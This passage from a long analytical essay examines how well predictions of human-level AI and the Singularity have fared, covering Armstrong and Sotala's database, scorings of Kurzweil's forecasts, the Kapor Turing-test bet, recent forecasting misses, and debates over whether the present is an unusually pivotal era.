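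Armstrong first had to reduce each prediction to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, and for a forecast that gave probabilities, he took the year assigned 50 per cent. If someone had dated only superintelligence, or AI slightly below human level, he used that date unadjusted. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 therefore became 2017, which was 24 years after he made the prediction.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, in line with the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was also in this range, 24 years after the 2005 book in which he published it. One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work sound important, but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. A rival theory, that people expect AI at the end of their own lives, fitted the data poorly. The predictions still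 varied widely, often by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning a large amount of familiar work, from insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts based on Moore's law treat AI as grind, often without explaining why no new insight is needed.

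### A mistake in the spreadsheet

The study's best-known finding was that experts predicted much the same dates as non-experts. In its data, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions fell in the 16-to-25-year range.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison was a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. It labelled 62 predictions "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published the data.

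Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters properly, using an edited version of the data from AI Impacts, the research group Grace worked for.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though both groups are small. People may choose to work on general intelligence because they already think it is close, so the difference doesn't show which group knows more.

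AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not really about general AI, which cut the 95 predictions to 65. The median date by Armstrong's method was 2030 both before and after the changes.

### What a constant distance shows

AI Impacts found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they placed AI (a correlation of 0.13), although one might expect the distance to shrink over time if forecasters learned from events. Predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI similarly far ahead. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all placed it less than the overall median of 30 years away.

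AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats this as some evidence that people were not using information about the world, since the world had changed and their answers had not. But a sensible forecaster can also keep giving the same distance. Suppose that AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it stays away for twenty years is then:

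0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5

Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and an even chance of arriving within twenty years. Then, for as long as it hasn't arrived, the date by which it has an even chance of arriving is always twenty years away. Someone who predicted "twenty years" every year from 1952 to 2012 would have been reasoning correctly, and would have had a one in eight chance of seeing all sixty years pass without AI. A fixed yearly chance is too simple an assumption, because computers improved enormously over that time, but sixty years of failure would not have been extraordinary bad luck.

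Repeated failed predictions also do not show that the event will never happen. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an amateur online catalogue, records that the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after the predicted deadline.

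Armstrong and Sotala also examined 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The times between making these predictions and the dates they gave were spread much as in the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. AI Impacts objected that predictions with shorter horizons fail first and are therefore overrepresented among known failures. For example, if people had made equal numbers of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year predictions in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and the predicted event had not happened by the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches. Ten-year predictions would be half of the known failures but only a third of all the predictions.

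Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the full set. If they don't, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Comparing predictions made before and after 2000 is a better test, and it slightly supports their suspicion.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

Good's predicted dates, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, were both wrong. He called the later date only "more probable than not", so missing it is only weak evidence against his judgement, and his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on when the first machine appears. In November 2026, a blogger reread the 1965 paper and noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimated that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027 (jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent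 Machine*).

Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware came true. According to Epoch AI's figures, $10,000 bought enough average AI chips in early 2023 to provide several times the computing power he attributed to the brain, though an AI chip's operations are simpler than the instructions he counted. His later, more pessimistic view that cheap hardware would not match the brain until 2029 or beyond was less accurate than his original forecast.

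His predictions about human-level machines have been much less accurate than those about the price of computing. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes him in 1988 as confident of "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010", which did not happen. According to LibraryThing's entry, his book of the same year allowed forty years, which would run until 2028.

Vinge's window has not closed yet, and he left few other dated claims to judge him by in the meantime.

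### Five scores for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in hundreds of short statements that critics could check. Kurzweil later judged 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. The 127 include 12 that he called "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong had nine volunteers rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, 34 volunteers made about 3,000 judgements of 105 predictions and found roughly half simply false. In 2022 a programmer reviewing the records of well-known futurists checked a Wikipedia list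 that a popular article had cited as proof that Kurzweil was 86 per cent accurate, and put the figure at 7 per cent.

| Scorer | What they scored | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86%, including near misses |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Youtopia volunteers | Statements about 2009 | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24%, including "weakly true" |
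| Programmer's review, 2022 | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |

Some of this difference comes from wording. In the discussion of the 2009 results, one reader complained that Kurzweil called something typical if it was unsurprising, and common if it was on sale at any price. Kurzweil also seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers. If a prediction says that people "use" a device, a generous judge will accept it if some people do, and a strict judge only if most people do.

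Partial credit matters just as much. A judge who allows a year or two of delay will pass predictions that another judge fails, and both judgments seem reasonable for a forecast about timing. Readers also disagreed about where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers scored these as separate statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50 per cent even though the only interesting part of the forecast was wrong.

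Kurzweil's score may depend most on which predictions are included. In the 2019 exercise, the highest-scoring statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Five statements, all about three-dimensional images, virtual reality or simulated touch, received only "false" ratings. Kurzweil had one mistaken idea about virtual reality and expressed it many times. His score would fall if the list included more of those statements and rise if it included more like the one about the underclass.

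Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance, because the statements were specific. That seems right, but nobody has worked out what score chance would give, or how well another informed person would have done in 1999. The scores are more useful for comparing parts of Kurzweil's record. His predictions did worse at twenty years than at ten. One reader noticed that he greatly overestimated progress in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including translation apps, live captions and the wide use of neural networks. His 2029 date for human-level AI is mainly a prediction about software.

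### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

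The test is much harder than most versions people have run. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.
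- The computer has to pass both parts before the end of 2029.

A committee of three chooses the judges and fixes the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member, and those two choose a third.

When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a much easier version of the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

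The best result so far comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

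This result would not have won the bet, in which each interview is 24 times as long. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the judges in such experiments were strangers who had only minutes and were not recruited to be adversarial, and that people who know language models are better at spotting them. GPT-4.5 also failed without its persona. In an earlier experiment, the judges said they relied mostly on language style and social and emotional traits rather than signs of intelligence, so a pass of this kind may reflect how a machine converses more than how intelligent it is. Newer research has not come closer to the bet's conditions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tested answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5 on more than 3,800 people, but each person made only one judgement.

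The bet is still open. In an October 2025 version of Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. The site's median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" test was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the deadline. The two estimates are inconsistent unless the forecasters thought the bet's rules made its test much easier to pass.

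### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts for the past two years have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

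| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
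| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

More than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered that survey in December 2024, and their median forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late. This error fits the distinction between grind and insight, since the question was about when a machine would produce a new idea.

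Todd's evidence has limits. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who gets that question wrong will predict too little progress on almost every benchmark, so the long list of misses contains fewer independent mistakes than it seems to. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

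Other assessments are more favourable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power.

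These results are consistent with the older failures. Simon, Good and the rest were predicting, decades ahead, machines that could do everything a person can, while Todd scored forecasts of test results and revenue a year or two ahead. A forecaster could easily underestimate progress on tests and still expect the Singularity too soon, because a machine may get top marks long before it can do the jobs the tests are supposed to prepare people for.

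### Which predictions people remember

Famous forecasts alone give a very different picture from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dramatic claims with short deadlines attract attention and are especially likely to fail.

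Selection can also work in a forecaster's favour. According to a Wired article about the 2002 launch of the Long Bets project, people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of predictions that prove correct, when their authors want the credit. To counter this, the project recorded the terms of predictions in advance and kept them public.

AI Impacts roughly estimated how much selection matters by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The dates in the surveys were about a decade later, probably because people with something exciting to say are more likely to volunteer a prediction. In the 1970s, too, the field as a whole seems to have been much less optimistic than its most quoted members. Simon had said in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and such statements gave early AI its reputation for wild optimism. But when the British researcher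 Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the field in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years, although this figure is crude because the choices included nothing between twenty and fifty.

A long list of predictions is only a partial test of a forecaster's judgement, because many of them may depend on the same assumption. Kurzweil's forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and wearable devices all needed computing to keep getting cheaper at about the rate he expected. They would tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them would be weaker evidence of his judgement than a hundred unrelated forecasts.

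### A window with four years left

Every dated prediction of human-level AI that had expired by the time of the 2012 study had failed. This is less damning than it sounds, because people will stop making such predictions once human-level AI arrives. Until then, every expired prediction will have failed, whether the arrival is four years away or four hundred.

The passing of time is better evidence. Suppose that someone in 2004 gave a 90 per cent chance to Vinge's window, spread evenly over its 26 years, and a 10 per cent chance to a later date or never. At the end of 2026, after 22 years without the event, the four remaining years have 4/26 of the original 90 per cent, or about 14 points, against 10 points for a later date or never. The chance that the window is right has therefore fallen from 90 per cent to about 58 per cent (14 out of 24).

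This calculation leaves out everything that happened in those years. Anyone who expected the machines of 2026 to be far weaker than they are should move some of the probability back into the window, and Todd's results suggest that most forecasters did expect weaker machines. How much to move depends on how closely success at mathematics and programming is connected with superhuman intelligence in general, and no track record can settle that question.

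Kurzweil's record is a reason to allow for delay. If most of his predictions for 2019 were false after twenty years, a thirty-year prediction from the same period needs a wide margin of error, though a narrower one for software than for nanobots. His 2029 date is still possible, since a forecaster who usually predicts events too early will sometimes get the date right.

A correct prediction would be only limited evidence of a forecaster's skill, because the predicted dates vary so widely. The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database range from dates that have already passed to dates beyond 2100, with a median of 2030. If human-level AI arrives at any time this century, someone in the database will probably have named a year close to the right one.

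## The probability of living in a special period

People can object to all of these dates without examining any trends or track records. Humans have existed for thousands of centuries and may exist for many more, but only a few generations can live just before the arrival of superhuman intelligence. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were one of them.

Freddie deBoer's 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle* states this objection most plainly. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe, and deBoer extends it to time. If the human species lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers about 0.03 per cent of that (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33). He concludes that people should not assume their own lives overlap with the most important part of human history, especially since they tend to overrate their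 own times. He counts Kurzweil and Hanson among those who make this mistake.

### MacAskill's prior

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) had already turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He calls a time influential if someone could do a great deal of good by using a given amount of money or effort then. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that will one day spread to other stars.

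He starts from a prior, the probability a claim deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. To set it, he has people reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is:

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

That is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million. Raising even this chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. MacAskill thought the arguments about superintelligence, which were informal and mostly not based on data, could not come close to a ratio of ten million.

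Very improbable things do happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and people rightly believe their eyes when they see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect an error in their reasoning. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who told his king that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages" to unify the country. (Qin did unify it, so Li Si was right about the opportunity, if not about the 10,000 ages.)

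This is a good reason for caution, but MacAskill's claim is different from Vinge's. A Singularity in 2030 would not make today's people the most influential ever if they could not change its outcome, or if something more important happened later. MacAskill's second argument, that later generations will know more and so do more good with the same money, is irrelevant to when superhuman machines will arrive.

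MacAskill associates Bostrom and Yudkowsky with a view that combines the two claims, in which the first superintelligence determines the whole future of civilisation. He points out that anyone who finds the hinge claim incredible has to reject that view too. The argument has much less force against someone who expects superhuman machines soon but doubts that they would determine the whole future.

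### The vast future in the calculation

MacAskill's prior is so small because he assumes a vast number of future people. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that many people consider this period decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the length of the future is uncertain, the prior has to be an average over the possible lengths.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this is the last century and a 90 per cent chance that there are a million centuries left, counting this one. The average is about 900,000 centuries, which might suggest a prior of 1 in 900,000 that this is the most influential of them. But if this is the last century, it is certainly the most influential one left, so the correct figure is:

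0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 10 per cent

By the same reasoning, Mogensen calculated that if the present generation had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, MacAskill's probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would rise by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

The mathematics is right, but almost all of the new prior comes from the assumed risk of extinction, so the result is little help to the Singularity writers. If they expect a short human future because superhuman machines are coming, they can't also use that short future as evidence that the machines are probably coming soon.

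### An event that can happen first only once

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection to the prior in a comment on an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He argued that the probability should decline over time, rather than be the same for every century, because some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out a later one.

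Ord suggested Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, and nothing else is known about how likely it is in each one, its chance in the next period is 1/(n + 2). Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for the next century. He preferred to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent in a version of the rule he liked better.

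MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers for superlatives. The first person would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions of people would follow. Ord agreed that the rule was not meant for such cases. Another commenter illustrated the difference between firsts and superlatives with the first year in which someone is called Steve and the year with the most Steves. The arrival of superhuman machines is a first, so Ord's rule suits the Singularity better than the hinge of history.

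MacAskill's objection about the starting date is harder to answer. Under Laplace's rule, if an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). The table applies this formula to the last four years of Vinge's window.

| Start of the count | Years without the event | Chance in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens | 200,000 | 0.002% |
| First civilisations | 10,000 | 0.04% |
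| Industrial Revolution, about 1760 | 266 | 1.5% |
| AI as a research field, 1956 | 70 | 5.3% |

The later starting dates make more sense. Stone Age hunters were not trying to build thinking machines, so their 200,000 years are almost no evidence of how hard the task is. But choosing 1956 relies on knowledge of how such machines could come about, so the prior no longer comes from the calendar alone.

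Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported a more careful estimate of this kind in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The organisation's researchers put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, based on little more than how long people had been working on it, how many researchers were involved and how much computing power they had used. These figures are modest, but a 20 per cent chance is too high for the arrival of AGI by 2100 to be an incredible coincidence.

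### Growth that cannot last

Karnofsky's best-known reply to the Copernican objection is that the present is already unusual, whatever happens with AI. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so after about 82 more centuries of growth at this rate, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. If that is impossible, growth at this rate must end by then, and the present century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. The growth must give way to stagnation, a faster explosion that reaches the limits sooner, or collapse.

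Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky did not rule out such an economy, but thought it would require a more radical transformation than anything in history so far. Such a transformation would also be a break with ordinary life, so the objection does little to make a long, uneventful future more plausible.

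MacAskill accepted that rapid growth was the best argument for thinking the present unusually influential. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, he wrote, people should assign at least a 10 per cent probability to its falling within the surrounding 10,000 years. But this doesn't single out the present century. Karnofsky reports in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that his readers commonly respond, "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?"

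A 10 per cent probability spread evenly over 100 centuries gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance. Karnofsky reached the same figure by assuming a 10 per cent chance that people launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years. He admitted that the figure was about a hundred times too low to support his own estimate of a 15 to 30 per cent chance that the present century is the most important. At the same rate, a window as short as Vinge's 26 years would have a chance of only about 1 in 4,000.

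So the argument succeeds against priors of one in a million or less, but it leaves a gap that other evidence has to fill. Karnofsky fills part of it by assuming that the long acceleration of world output will resume, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Counting years, people or progress

In a reply to deBoer, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander (2024) argues that the right way to calculate the probability of an event falling within a given lifetime depends on what causes the event. Asteroids strike at random times, so deBoer's 0.03 per cent is correct for the largest strike in human history. The greatest playwright could be anyone, so the chance that this person is alive now depends on the share of all people born so far who are alive now, about 7 per cent. Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, and Alexander roughly estimates that 15 per cent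 of all proportional growth in productivity has happened during deBoer's lifetime.

Following Hanson, he then defined the Singularity as an economic change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. Such a change has happened twice, so he doubled the 15 per cent and put the chance of another within a lifetime at about 30 per cent.

Alexander is right that years are the wrong unit. Nuclear weapons were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a random century of the Stone Age, but deBoer's method treats the two as equal. The share of people alive today is a less secure basis, because it leaves out everyone not yet born. As Alexander acknowledges, the 7 per cent shows only that nobody should be amazed if this generation turned out to be the last. It is not the probability that this generation will be the last, since trillions of people may follow.

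The 30 per cent estimate is weaker still. It assumes that two past transitions give a reliable rate and that the next transition depends on progress in the same way as they did. It also includes cases where the economy grows much faster but no superhuman mind exists.

In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer wrote that by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They were right to think so, because they were living through the Industrial Revolution, but they would have been wrong to conclude that superhuman intelligence was near. Fast change makes some large event more likely but doesn't show which event it will be. DeBoer also argued that progress has slowed since about 1970, which would mean that people now see less of it in a lifetime.

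Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. That describes this exchange well, since neither deBoer's 0.03 per cent nor Alexander's 30 per cent depends on how AI works.

### Evidence against a low prior

Alexander also wrote that priors are "easy-come, easy-go". The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately disregard that figure.

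This is true, but the Hollywood sign is such good evidence because it can't be seen from other cities. Signs of a decisive era are much more common. In 2019 MacAskill listed early Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars as times when people could have had strong reasons to think they lived at the hinge of history. He considered a case in which only one of the past hundred centuries had looked this way. Such evidence would then have a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary century, so it could be at most 100 times likelier in a decisive one.

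The next table applies a ratio of 100 to several of the priors.

| Claim | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential people (MacAskill, 2020, lower population) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Most influential century (MacAskill, 2019) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Century that launches a galaxy-wide civilisation (Karnofsky) | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
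| First decisive event, such as extinction, in the next century (Ord) | 5% | 84% |

The claims differ somewhat, but most of the disagreement comes from the priors. People who accept the same evidence can end up almost certain or almost completely unconvinced.

MacAskill's ratio may be too low for AI. In a January 2026 discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, one commenter proposed that superintelligence is especially likely in decades when AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon. Superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before such signs, or centuries after them. The Reformation felt momentous but showed none of these signs, so it is a poor example of a false alarm about AI. The early decades of AI research are a better example, since the field was also making surprising progress and some of its founders expected human-level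 machines within twenty years.

### What it would take to restore 90 per cent

The same arithmetic shows how much recent progress should count for someone who in 2004 gave Vinge's window 90 per cent, spread evenly over its years. The 22 empty years alone have cut that belief to about 58 per cent, or odds of:

(0.9 × 4/26) : 0.1 ≈ 1.38 to 1

A 90 per cent belief means odds of 9 to 1. To bring the odds back up to that from 1.38 to 1, the evidence would have to be about 6.5 times (9 ÷ 1.38) as likely if the Singularity is coming by 2030 as if it is not.

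Suppose progress as fast as that of the past two years had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the Singularity was coming by 2030. Seeing such progress would restore the original belief only if it had less than about a 14 per cent chance of happening otherwise. If that chance was 50 per cent, the ratio of the two chances would be 1.8 and the belief would rise only to about 71 per cent.

Requiring a ratio of 6.5 is not extreme. But the recent successes can't be multiplied together as if they were independent, because the same few models and enormous spending produced most of them.

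The required ratio is 26/4, or 6.5, the factor by which the empty years have reduced the window's share. Evidence of that strength restores any starting belief. Someone who gave the window only 10 per cent in 2004 should now give it 1.7 per cent, and the evidence would bring them back to 10. Such progress can offset 22 empty years, but it can't show whether the starting belief was reasonable.

The 58 per cent also depends on the even spread. If someone had put a third of the 90 per cent in the final four years, the belief would now be 75 per cent. With an even spread and no further evidence, it falls to 51 per cent at the end of 2027, 41 per cent at the end of 2028 and 26 per cent at the end of 2029.

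### Possible, near or begun

To argue that a Singularity is possible, a writer needs only a mechanism that nothing rules out, such as Good's machine that designs better machines. The Copernican objection doesn't affect this claim, because the event could happen in any century. To show that it is near, the writer also needs a date, and the prior and the empty years affect how probable that date is. To show that it has begun, the writer needs evidence of a process already under way, such as a steadily shrinking time between improvements.

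Evidence can support one of these claims without settling the others. If Vinge's hard takeoff is coming, the Singularity could be a month away even though the process leading to it hasn't started. In a soft takeoff, that process could already have started while superhuman intelligence was still decades away.

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AI's progress towards human-level intelligence to a climb up a mountain into a cloud. From the valley, the idea of the cloud is useful because it helps the hikers prepare, for example by packing ropes for the poor visibility. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually and they can't agree on when they have entered the cloud. Later they all agree that they are above it. People can plan sensibly for a transition even if they can never say exactly when it began.

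Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred years ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI to advance quickly, gives a range from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27 per cent chance that such AI will have arrived by then.

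Ranges this wide are easy to defend, partly because the evidence does not justify narrower ones and partly because hardly anything could refute them. Forecasters are unlikely to be alive when a hundred-year range ends. Vinge's window is easier to refute, since it will be plainly wrong if 2030 ends without the event. But a wide range is little help to someone who needs to know which decade to prepare for. A single year seems more helpful but is often misleading because, as *Broad Timelines* observes, most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

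### Acting on a window without believing in it

A range can still guide a decision if it gives the probability over the years that matter. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, and he thinks a new book would take roughly five years to write and have an effect. So a book might come too late, but it probably would not.

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the event. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million is worth taking if the probability is above 1 per cent. That decision is the same whether the chance of a Singularity by 2030 is 58 or 90 per cent, and someone who thinks it will probably not happen can still have good reason to prepare.

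Ord distinguishes hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, from betting everything on them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't ignore the warning just because it probably won't erupt. One of the common mistakes listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Waiting for certainty is no better, because certainty may come too late to do much. But someone who gives up a degree or a pension because they expect the world to change soon is betting, and will be worse off if the change takes thirty years.

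In 2019 MacAskill similarly found it plausible that people should put significant resources into preparing for a decisive century, whether they thought the chance of living in one was 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He disagreed about how much to spend now and how much to save. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who think the present is ordinary have a strong reason to leave their money to a later, better-informed generation.

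The prior therefore still affects what we should do, even when it is extremely small. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, a precaution is worth taking only if the stakes are almost unimaginably large, and MacAskill acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value.

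## Studies of the predictors: lifespan, religion and interest

Some critics have examined the forecasters instead of their forecasts. Many people who expected the Singularity also hoped to benefit from it, and the critics suspected that this hope had influenced the predicted dates. They have looked for the source of the hope in the fear of death, in religion and in money.

### The Maes-Garreau hypothesis

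In 1993, the year of Vinge's paper, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk in Austria titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Maes collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find, and every predicted date matched the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

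In 2007, Kevin Kelly retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, and turned it into a general law. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope among believers in the Singularity. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology are dated no later than that point.

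Kelly's law is looser than what Maes reported, because any date before the predictor's death satisfies it, whereas the dates in her report fell right at the end of a normal life. Kelly also gathered all the Singularity predictions he could find, and in half of them the predicted date fell before the predictor's death. That is less than the majority his law requires, and he reached even that figure by assuming that everyone would live to 100.

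The assumed lifespan makes a large difference, as the ages of some of the best-known forecasters show.

| Writer | Born | Event and date | Age in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge | 1944 | Singularity, 2005 to 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Human-level AI, 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Singularity, 2045 | 97 |
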